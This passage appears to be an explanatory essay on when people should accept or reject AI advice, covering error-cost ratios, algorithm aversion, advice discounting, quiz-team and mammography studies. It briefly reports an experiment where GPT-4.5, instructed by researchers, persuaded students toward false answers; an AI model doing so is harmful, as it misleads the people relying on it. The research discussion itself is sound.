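| Actual behaviour | 34% | 20% | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Full acceptance | 100% | 100% | 8 | 1.6 |
| Perfect discrimination | 100% | 0% | 21 | never |

Extra suspicion would have removed nearly half of these people's gain, but it would have made advice worth taking at a slightly higher $k$. Perfect discrimination would have helped far more than any change in bias.

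Accepting all AI advice gives a larger gain than people's actual behaviour if all errors are equally bad, but it does worse once $k$ passes about 1.3. A dermatologist who thinks being misled is 1.5 times as bad as missing a correction therefore has good reason to be reluctant to accept every AI suggestion.

Because these people are so poor at telling right advice from wrong, their best policy depends almost entirely on $k$. If $k$ is 1, the best they could do is follow 91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice, for a gain of about 8.5 corrections per 100 cases, hardly more than they would get by accepting everything. If $k$ is 3, the best they could do is follow 11% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice, for a gain of less than half a correction per 100 cases. That is still better in theory than refusing all advice, but the difference would be too small to notice in practice, and refusing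 would save the time spent reading the advice.

The AI systems in these datasets are old. A simple text classifier judged whether hotel reviews were fake, a small image-recognition network rated moles in one of the skin cancer datasets, and ChatGPT 3.5 judged news headlines and was right 52% of the time, counting "unsure" as wrong. The data are evidence of how people respond to advice, but very weak evidence of how accurate AI is now. Greater accuracy would change the result a great deal. People in the pooled data were right about 69% of the time unaided. If they treated advice the same way but it came from a system that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, refusal would be better only if $k$ exceeded about 15.

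### Weak systems and skilled people

Rejecting all advice is more likely to reduce errors when the system is weak or the person is skilled. These are the same case because the condition depends only on the ratio of their odds. The chatbot in the film experiments of Marcoccia and colleagues is an extreme example. It was wrong almost every time, so it could correct almost no mistakes, and rejecting all its advice would reduce errors at practically any value of $k$.

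Two of the pooled datasets show how much the ratio can vary. People judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they needed to follow correct advice at least 1.4 times as often as wrong advice to do as well as they would have by refusing it all. For the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the AI 87%. Even accepting all of the AI's advice would have been better than refusing it all, unless $k$ exceeded 6.4. Ignoring AI advice would therefore have been roughly the right policy for the book reviews but a bad mistake for the hotel reviews.

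Newer models can also do poorly on hard enough tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people with recent models on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. They chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes. Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and the most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time. Sonnet was right and the people's answer wrong on 15.5% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 12.7%, so refusal would beat full acceptance if $k$ were only a little above 1.2.

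Shi and colleagues also collected answers from people who had seen Sonnet's three leading candidate answers. On questions that Sonnet got right, these groups did 7.3 percentage points better than unaided groups. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%, so people would have done very slightly better without this help. With a different kind of help, in which Gemini split each question into smaller parts, overall accuracy was 64.5%. The comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused these differences, but it suggests that whether rejecting advice reduces errors can depend on the form of the advice.

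### Costly errors

High stakes, which people often cite to defend refusal, don't by themselves raise $k$, because $k$ is a ratio. A melanoma that a doctor misses because a program classified it as harmless is as dangerous as one the doctor misses unaided. If every error in a task is equally harmful, $k$ is 1, and the policy with the fewest errors is best.

$k$ is high only when following wrong advice does a worse kind of harm than missing a correction. This often depends on what the advice recommends. Suppose a missed melanoma is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy. If the doctor thinks a mole is harmless and the program rates it suspicious, following wrong advice means a needless biopsy, while rejecting right advice means a missed melanoma, so $k$ is 1/20. If the doctor wants a biopsy and the program rates the mole harmless, the harms are reversed and $k$ is 20. The doctor therefore has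 much more reason to follow the program in the first case than in the second, even if it is equally accurate in both.

The clinic could therefore let the program add biopsies but never cancel them. That rule would prevent the worst mistakes the program could cause and keep its most valuable corrections, which the clinic would lose by rejecting all its advice. The rule would also lead to more needless biopsies, which might become a serious problem if the program raised many false alarms.

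If a company wrongly follows an AI agent's advice to delete a database, it can't undo the mistake, whereas wrongly rejecting the advice wastes only some storage space. Here $k$ might be in the thousands, so refusing such advice is sensible even if the agent is usually right.

### Shared errors

The examples so far that used only $h$ and $a$ assumed independent errors, but real errors are rarely independent. In the questions that Shi and colleagues used, the people and Sonnet were both wrong 22% of the time, compared with the 13% we would expect if their errors were independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that people and language models also tend to make the same errors in forecasting. Even when the researchers prompted a model to take a contrarian approach or use different information, the errors stayed positively correlated in nearly all cases.

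Shared errors make advice less useful because the AI can't correct a mistake that it also makes. In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, users who could perfectly tell correct advice from incorrect advice would have made 21 corrections per 100 cases, compared with about 24 if the errors had been independent. If a system made exactly the same mistakes as its user, the two would never disagree, and refusing its advice would add no errors and save some time.

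Shared errors can also do active harm in a way the formula leaves out. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when the person and the AI have relied on the same misleading clue. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats each party's evidence as a collection of clues, some of which both have seen. In this model, a person who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice and gives too little weight to the clues that only they have.

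In this model, a person can be less accurate with AI advice than without it, and a more capable AI can lower their accuracy further by supplying more evidence to double-count. If they take the AI's evidence at face value, the advice can make them less accurate than they would be alone only when they already have more than half of that evidence. The loss is fairly small. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would, at worst, be right 78.6% of the time with the advice.

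Discounting AI advice helps against double-counting, in which people count evidence they share with the AI twice. Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, and estimated that participants gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. At that weight, double-counting could make someone less accurate than they were alone only if at least 86% of the AI's evidence overlapped with theirs. This supports uniform discounting, and Kong and colleagues accordingly say that full trust isn't always best.

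Applying the same discount to both models protected people, but it also limited how much they gained from the stronger one, GPT-4o. AI assistance raised these people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet those who used GPT-4o would have done even better by simply adopting its answers. In a simulation, giving GPT-4o's evidence the right weight added about 2.6 points, while the same change added almost nothing for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b.

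### Advice that is most convincing when wrong

The case for rejecting all AI advice is strongest when people are *more* likely to follow wrong advice than right advice. Discrimination is then negative, and people who read advice carefully to decide whether to follow it do worse than if they tossed a coin.

The first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came close to producing this situation. In it, 123 students answered questions about physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the last conversation, it always argued against the student's first answer, on a question the student had been very unsure about. Students adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false. The difference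 could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that students couldn't tell true answers from false ones. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

When discrimination is zero, the arguments don't help the listener, and the choice depends only on which party is right more often. A person should follow the AI without listening to its reasons if they know it has the better record, and reject its advice if they know their own record is better.

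Students were somewhat able to tell true answers from false ones when they knew more. Across this experiment and a second one, the first question they discussed was one they had answered with great confidence. On that question, they switched to a true opposing answer 84% of the time and to a false one 57% of the time. People may therefore be worst at judging advice when they know little about a question, which is when they most want advice.

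These rates are much higher than the 34% and 20% in the pooled data, where the older systems mostly gave a bare verdict or a probability. GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade and could argue back. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, so the rates for their users probably fall somewhere in between. Persuasive systems lower the level of harm at which refusing advice becomes the better policy. If people in the pooled data had followed advice as readily as these students did, taking it would have gained them 5.3 right answers per 100 cases instead of 4.5, but refusal would have become the better policy once $k$ passed 1.5.

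### What universal checking can catch

Unlike refusing or discounting all AI advice, checking all of it can reveal whether each piece is right. If checks took no time and never failed, a person who checked everything would reach the bottom row of the table. But checks take time, and short ones miss errors.

Suppose a reviewer has 100 minutes to check 100 AI outputs, five of which contain errors. If a one-minute check catches 30% of errors, checking every output for one minute will catch 1.5 errors on average. Now suppose the system flags 20 outputs as doubtful, and these contain four of the five errors. If a five-minute check catches 90% of errors, checking only the flagged outputs for five minutes each will catch 3.6 errors on average, more than twice as many in the same time.

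These numbers are made up, but there is good evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and notes that it has proved hard to reduce. Flagging helps with this too, since errors make up 20% of the flagged pile in the example and only 5% of the whole.

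The example assumes more accurate flags than models' stated confidence is likely to provide. If the system flagged 20 outputs at random, they would contain only one error on average, and the reviewer would catch fewer errors than by checking everything. To beat checking everything, the flagged outputs have to include at least a third of the errors. Shi and colleagues measured how well models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. If confidence scores follow bell curves, flags this accurate would capture slightly more than two of the five errors, and the reviewer would catch about two. That is more than the 1.5 caught by checking everything but far fewer than the 3.6 in the example, and the reviewer would never check the errors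 the model made confidently.

Checking everything becomes harder as AI use grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by 50%. More accurate AI doesn't necessarily make checking easier either, because the remaining errors are rarer and reviewers miss more of them. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a backlog and finds that when risky drafts become more common, reviewers let more moderately risky drafts through unread. A rule that staff must check everything can therefore lead to selective checking, with hurried staff deciding what to check.

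Some checks are quick and reliable enough to make checking everything the better policy. In the example, checking everything would beat selective checking even for the well-flagged pile if a one-minute check caught more than 72% of errors. Looking up whether a cited court case exists takes about a minute and nearly always settles the question, so a lawyer can sensibly do it for every citation. Finding out whether the case supports the argument takes much longer, so a lawyer with 100 citations and 100 minutes will have to choose which cases to read.

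## Do people already give machine advice too little weight?

Telling people to distrust AI makes sense if they currently trust it too much, but if they already give it less weight than it deserves, the instruction will make their decisions worse. Psychologists have worried about this since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons of expert judgment with statistical formulas and found that the formulas predicted better. Experts who heard the results were sceptical. A later analysis of 136 studies put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

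Researchers call it *algorithm aversion* when people prefer human judgment to an algorithm that is at least as good, and *algorithm appreciation* when people prefer the algorithm even though it is no better. Experiments have found both.

### After people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people played a business school admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, and predicted how well each had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

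The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned how accurate they had been. Another saw the model's 15 predictions beside the true results, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and the last had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

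People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of practice results, 83% saw the model do better, but the group as a whole was still less likely to bet on it than people who had seen none of its results. This happened in all four studies that varied what people saw, although in one of them the difference was no longer significant when the group was limited to those who saw the model do better.

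This is odder given what the participants believed. In the largest study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right position, but it placed only about 6. People who had seen both its results and their own expected about 16, so seeing the model perform had made their expectations more realistic. They still expected it to get nearly twice as many states right as they would. But among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, only 55% of those who had seen it err bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

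People did not consistently lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger errors. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive a human's mistake more readily than the same mistake by an algorithm. The director of the skin clinic, who stopped trusting AI after it missed one melanoma, may be doing the same if the clinic's doctors also miss melanomas.

This reluctance can be reduced, however. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

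### Before people see it err

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. In one of their judge-advisor experiments, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm had averaged those guesses. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

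The result held for less mechanical questions. When people predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and other people's advice a weight of 0.21. When they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict this last result. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 14 points more weight than the algorithm's, so they overestimated the participants' dislike of algorithms.

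The two papers can both be right because they put people in different situations:

| What people compared | Had they seen errors? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The same advice, labelled as an algorithm's or as other people's | No | Gave it a weight of 0.45 as an algorithm's and 0.30 as people's |
| An algorithm's estimate and another person's | No | 88% chose the algorithm |
| An algorithm's estimate and their own | No | 66% chose the algorithm |
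| An algorithm's estimate and their own | Yes | Chose the algorithm less often than people who had not seen it err |

The first three rows come from Logg and colleagues and the last from Dietvorst and colleagues. Whether people had seen errors explains most of the disagreement between the two. Before they saw any results, Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent, much like Logg's. Many real decisions resemble this early stage, because nobody learns for years whether a forecast was right. But people who use an AI tool daily see it make mistakes every week.

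People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment they would otherwise rely on. When Logg and colleagues asked participants to rank states by airline passengers, 88% chose the algorithm over a stranger's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. The task was otherwise the same, and both groups had equal confidence in the algorithm, so the gap came from people overvaluing their own judgment rather than doubting the machine.

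Choosing a source also differs from weighing its advice. Participants in the airline task chose a source before they had made an estimate or even seen the information about the state. In the photograph task, participants already had an answer, and they moved less than halfway towards an almost perfect one. Someone can therefore prefer an algorithm and still underuse its advice. In a paper on forecasting, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) similarly found that people's preference for a human or an algorithmic advisor did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

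### Discounting everyone's advice

People underuse advice from other people too. They tend to give their own opinion more weight than an advisor's even when the advisor is at least as good, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. The best weight for an equally able advisor's opinion is usually 0.5, but people typically give it 0.30 to 0.35.

People take the quality of advice into account, but they adjust too little for it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and examined which features of the people and the tasks predicted how much weight advice received. Only information suggesting how good the advice was had an independent effect.

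To tell egocentric discounting from algorithm aversion, a researcher needs two comparisons. Giving people the same advice under a human label and a machine label shows any dislike of machines. Comparing the weight people give advice with the weight that would make them most accurate shows how much they discount advice of any kind. The pooled data from Berger and colleagues show a low uptake of correct advice, 34%, but we cannot tell from that figure alone which of the two was responsible.

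In one experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues compared the weight people gave to advice with the ideal weight. They told some participants that their advice came from one person chosen at random from a pool of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. Participants again gave the algorithm more weight, an average of 0.34 compared with 0.24 for the person. But the best weight was about 0.5 for one person's advice and nearly 1 for an average of 314 people, so participants underused the algorithm's advice more, falling short by 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the person's.

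The formulas for combining two independent estimates show how much accuracy people lose by giving advice too little weight. If a participant's own guess has an error variance of 1, giving the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 reduces the variance to 0.64, when 0.5 was possible. Giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 reduces it to 0.44, when almost 0 was possible. If a warning about AI halved that weight to 0.17, the variance would rise to 0.69, and the participant would do worse with an excellent algorithm than people did with one stranger.

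Discounting advice has a reasonable defence. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter on advice-taking, accepts that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that trusting too readily in everyday life can turn out very badly. Laboratory advisors seldom lie or want to sell anything, but some advisors elsewhere do, and a habit of holding back may be a sensible protection against them. This defence works better for advice from strangers than for advice from a tool with a known record, because the record removes much of the uncertainty that the habit protects against.

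Doctors' resistance to statistical tools may also come mostly from favoring their own judgment over advice from any source. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) reviews evidence that clinicians often prefer their own judgment to an algorithm's, but notes that nobody has yet directly compared how they treat human and algorithmic advice. Without that comparison, a hospital can't know whether a doctor who overrides the software would have listened to a colleague.

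### Experts discount more

Experts seem especially hard to advise. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in American national security, many of whom made forecasts at work. The questions included the photograph, Tesla's sales of electric cars, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the weight of 0.30 usual in such studies. Their reluctance therefore looks like strong egocentric discounting rather than a dislike of algorithms.

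The professionals were also less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it came from people. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm hurt the experts' accuracy. The evidence for this is limited, because it comes from three forecasts and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. The advice for that forecast was a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016, and the sanctions came on 29 December.

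The study scored forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for full confidence in the wrong outcome. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions, an average of 0.68. A forecaster who answered "50%" to every question would have scored 0.5. Advice this poor can't show that experts should have listened more, even if the public happened to gain from it, so the experiment is much better evidence that experts ignore advice than that ignoring it makes their forecasts worse.

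Older work supports the same conclusion, though. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people with more knowledge of a subject relied less on a forecasting rule and did worse as a result. Logg and colleagues cite another experiment in which practising attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did.

Experts are sometimes right to discount advice. If a specialist's error variance is half the advisor's, the best weight on the advice is only one third. A low weight becomes a mistake when the specialist keeps giving it to a system that has become more accurate than they are. Specialists who rightly learned to ignore last year's software are especially likely to make this mistake, because AI systems improve much faster than people do.

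### What the averages hide

Two large reviews examine whether people prefer humans or AI. Both measure the preference with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value in either review means that people favoured the human.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at a task and whether the task calls for attention to the individual. Coders who had not taken part in the studies rated each task on both. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks where it seems capable and nobody needs personal treatment, such as predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. The average result for such tasks was 0.27 in AI's favour, while for all others it was 0.50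 in favour of humans.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. These are the averages after the researchers removed eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

If the aim is accuracy, the top right cell is the worrying one, because people there prefer a human even though AI seems better at the task. A patient who believes their skin is unusual might reject the mole program for this reason without doubting its record. Telling that patient how accurate the program is may not help much unless they also learn how it performs on people like them.

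Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. The average effect size (*d*) was −0.21, a small aversion to AI. At that size, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human alternative about 56% of the time. The results varied widely, and a new one would be expected to fall anywhere from about −1.2 to 0.8. One can therefore predict very little from the average about how a particular group of people will treat a particular tool.

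The setting and the type of AI explain some of the spread. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management, and most negative toward AI with a body, such as a robot. By contrast, Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The two reviews grouped the studies differently and counted different kinds of response, so neither finding reliably predicts how people will respond to a new robot.

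The trend over time matters more for a policy of distrust. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI has weakened, especially in judgments of AI's competence, and has come close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in studies with more realistic conditions. Part of the apparent general dislike of machines was probably a reaction to unfamiliar technology described in an artificial setting. Qin and colleagues included only articles from 2022 or earlier, which provide almost no evidence about people who have since used chatbots every day.

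An average of zero means only that people respond to AI as they do to a human, and they discount human advice heavily, so it doesn't show that underreliance is disappearing too. If staff treated a very accurate program as they treat a colleague of ordinary ability, their aversion would be zero, but they would still waste most of its advice. Many results in both reviews also measure attitudes, such as whether people like a service or think it competent, rather than how far they moved towards its advice.

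### The same weight every time

Work from 2026 focuses less on whether people like machines than on whether they adjust to each case. In *Human-algorithm collaboration with private information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) study what they call naïve advice weighting, in which a person mixes their own forecast with the algorithm's in about the same proportion every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

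A shop manager who always averages their own sales forecast with an algorithm's can underrely on the algorithm one day and overrely on it the next. Suppose that on an ordinary day the algorithm predicts 100 sales, the manager predicts 140 for no good reason, and the shop sells 100. The average, 120, is too high because the manager gave the algorithm too little weight. The next day there is a street festival that the algorithm has no data on. It predicts 100 again, the manager predicts 200, and the shop sells 200. The average, 150, is too low because the manager gave the algorithm too much weight.

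Uniform discounting still gives the algorithm the same weight in every case, only a lower one. If the manager cuts that weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the error on the festival day shrinks from 50 to 10, but the error on the ordinary day grows from 20 to 36. Whether the shop gains depends on how many festivals there are. The manager would do far better to follow the algorithm unless they could name a fact it lacked.

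In *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026), Zonca and colleagues ran two experiments to test how well 89 people adapted to seven artificial advisors. Some advisors were better than the participant and some worse, some were overconfident and others too cautious, and one had the participant's own strengths and weaknesses. People improved with advice, but less than they could have. They gave their own judgment too much weight, and they struggled to apply what they knew about an advisor in general to individual answers. Both problems persisted when the researchers told participants how good they and the advisor were.

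The gap between what people achieved and what they could have achieved was particularly large with the best advisors, as it was in Logg's comparison of one person with 314. This is a serious objection to a uniform policy of distrust, because giving advice even less weight would do the most harm when the advice is best. The gap is also evidence against the hope that publishing a tool's accuracy will be enough to correct people's underuse of good advice.

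### Two error rates from a quiz tournament

These experiments mostly involve numbers and strangers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players who badly wanted to win, competing in teams at two quiz tournaments. Each team played with two AI partners. On the questions relevant here, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, the answers of an AI picked at random 59%, and the final answers 82%. The question writers had tried to make the questions hard for the AIs, which used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that are now well out of date.

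Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of their opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%, and they conclude that underreliance was the bigger problem. But the two percentages have different bases. The first is a share of 998 cases in which the team was wrong and an AI had the right answer, and the second is a share of 666 cases in which the team was right. In 604 of those 666 cases, at least one AI agreed with the team, so the team had little reason to change its answer. The two bases also add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study, so the rates are best read as approximate.

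It is fairer to compare only the cases in which neither AI agreed with the team's first answer:

| | All teams | Teams confident of their first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Team wrong, an AI right: team kept its answer | 2.0% of 967 | 8.3% of 157 |
| Team right, both AIs wrong: team gave up its answer | 12.9% of 62 | 8.9% of 56 |

Across all teams, the order is now reversed, and overreliance is the more common error. Among confident teams, the two rates are nearly equal. The overreliance figures come from only eight and five cases, respectively, so they could easily have turned out differently, but they don't support the claim that these players were too suspicious of AI.

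The players were very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even when they were confident, they abandoned a wrong answer about 92% of the time and a right one about 9% of the time. Unlike a cancer diagnosis or a sales forecast, a quiz answer is often easy to recognise once somebody has suggested it.

Teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of the 31 decisions (64.5%) in which one AI repeated their mistake and the other had the right answer. Those 20 decisions make up about half of the 39 cases of underreliance. Each counts as underreliance on the AI that was right, but the team was also falsely reassured by the AI that was wrong. More suspicion of AI in general would not obviously have helped, since it would have reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad.

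In another part of the game, the AI partners could answer without asking, and a team could mute either of them. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving both partners on. Teams decided whether to mute a partner mainly by how accurate it had recently been, so they were rejecting a particular tool based on evidence. But they usually muted a partner later than they should have, and when they acted too early, it was by almost ten questions on average.

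### Where each error prevails

People underrely on AI most when they already have their own answer, especially if they are confident, are experts, or have seen the system make mistakes. The better the advice, the more they lose by underrelying on it. This is easy to see in numerical forecasts, because people can move part of the way towards the advice and feel that they have taken it into account.

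Overreliance is more common among people who have no answer of their own. Quiz teams that were unsure or had no answer adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and it was wrong in about a quarter of those cases. Adopting its answers was still a good policy, since the teams had little to lose, but it would be a poor one with a worse AI. The people who accepted film details that a chatbot had made up were in the same position, but they didn't know how unreliable it was.

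Within one tournament, Gor and colleagues found that a strong team tended to reject too much AI advice and a weak team tended to accept too much, while teams of middling ability struck the best balance. The senior dermatologist at the skin clinic is therefore likely to discount the mole program already, while the new trainee is likely to defer to it. A memo telling everyone to trust the program less might protect the trainee from some of its mistakes, but it would also give the dermatologist another reason to ignore the program when it is right.

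## What happens to results when people set accurate AI advice aside?

If a dermatologist at a skin clinic ignores a program that rates moles, patients are worse off only if the dermatologist would have done better with its help. To find out, the clinic needs to know how often its doctors are right alone, how often they are right when they see the program's ratings, and how often the program is right alone. The difference between the first two figures is what the clinic would lose by switching the program off. The difference between the last two is what the doctors add or take away by deciding when to override it. Studies with consistent results can seem to contradict each other if they report different comparisons.

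### Better than people alone, worse than the better party

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments came from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

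In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, though their mistakes in using it left them 4 points below the AI alone. An organisation that refused the AI would have relied on people alone and missed the 14-point gain. The finding that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two is a good reason to consider letting the AI decide by itself, but not a reason to ignore it.

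The same researchers also tested people on classifying birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with its advice 90%. Refusing the advice would have lowered people's accuracy by 9 points, even though they were better at the task than the AI. If the errors were independent, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews, so people used the advice far better on the birds. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than an AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That is a guess, but it fits the study by Jones and colleagues, in which students who knew more were better at judging GPT-4.5's arguments.

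Across all the experiments, advice improved people's performance by an average of 0.74 standard deviations when the AI was better at the task than the person, and by 0.46 when the person was better. Results varied widely, so these averages don't guarantee that any particular tool will help. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that researchers may not have studied the arrangements people use outside the laboratory.

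The experiments are also old by AI standards. The more recent pooled analysis by Berger and colleagues found the same order, with people who received advice performing about halfway between people alone and the AI. Many of the systems in that analysis were old too.

### Breast screening with and without AI

A trial in a working health service gives a more realistic comparison, because the group without AI gets the care that patients would otherwise receive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. After a few exclusions,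 the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

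These rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 1.4 more for every 1,000 women, with no increase in the rate of false alarms. The program also reduced the radiologists' reading workload. A screening service that refused it would therefore have found fewer cancers with more work, even with two trained specialists reading each scan. A service that has only one radiologist read each scan might lose more by refusing it.

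It is harder to say how many deaths refusal would cause. About 82 cancers were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did. But because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. The AI group had about 65 more diagnoses in total, so the other group probably had about that many tumours that nobody had found yet. Some of these would become dangerous later, and treating them early might save lives, but others might never cause harm. The trial's main results count cancers, not deaths, so they can't show how many of each kind there were.

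The trial also tested a whole screening process in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It is good evidence against refusing to use the program, but it doesn't show whether radiologists were right when they overruled the program.

### Hard diagnoses

The fallback was much weaker in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other's reasoning. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the researchers built the test by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations.

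Each consultation begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to name a disease. A separate language model with the full case file releases findings only when asked, and makes up plausible results for tests the original doctors never ordered. A third model grades the diagnosis, counting it as right if it would lead to much the same treatment as the correct one. Physicians reviewed 508 of the released findings and judged that none gave the diagnosis away.

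Microsoft's MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet and in 22% when they couldn't. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The tests the system chose also cost less, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

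The accuracy apparently lost by refusing AI depends on what replaces it. The system's lead is 61 percentage points over doctors who may not look anything up, but 47 over doctors working more normally. Even the smaller gap probably overstates the loss at most hospitals, where a generalist with a baffling case usually asks a colleague or refers the patient to a specialist. Microsoft compared its system only with individual physicians, so nobody knows how much a team of specialists would have narrowed the gap.

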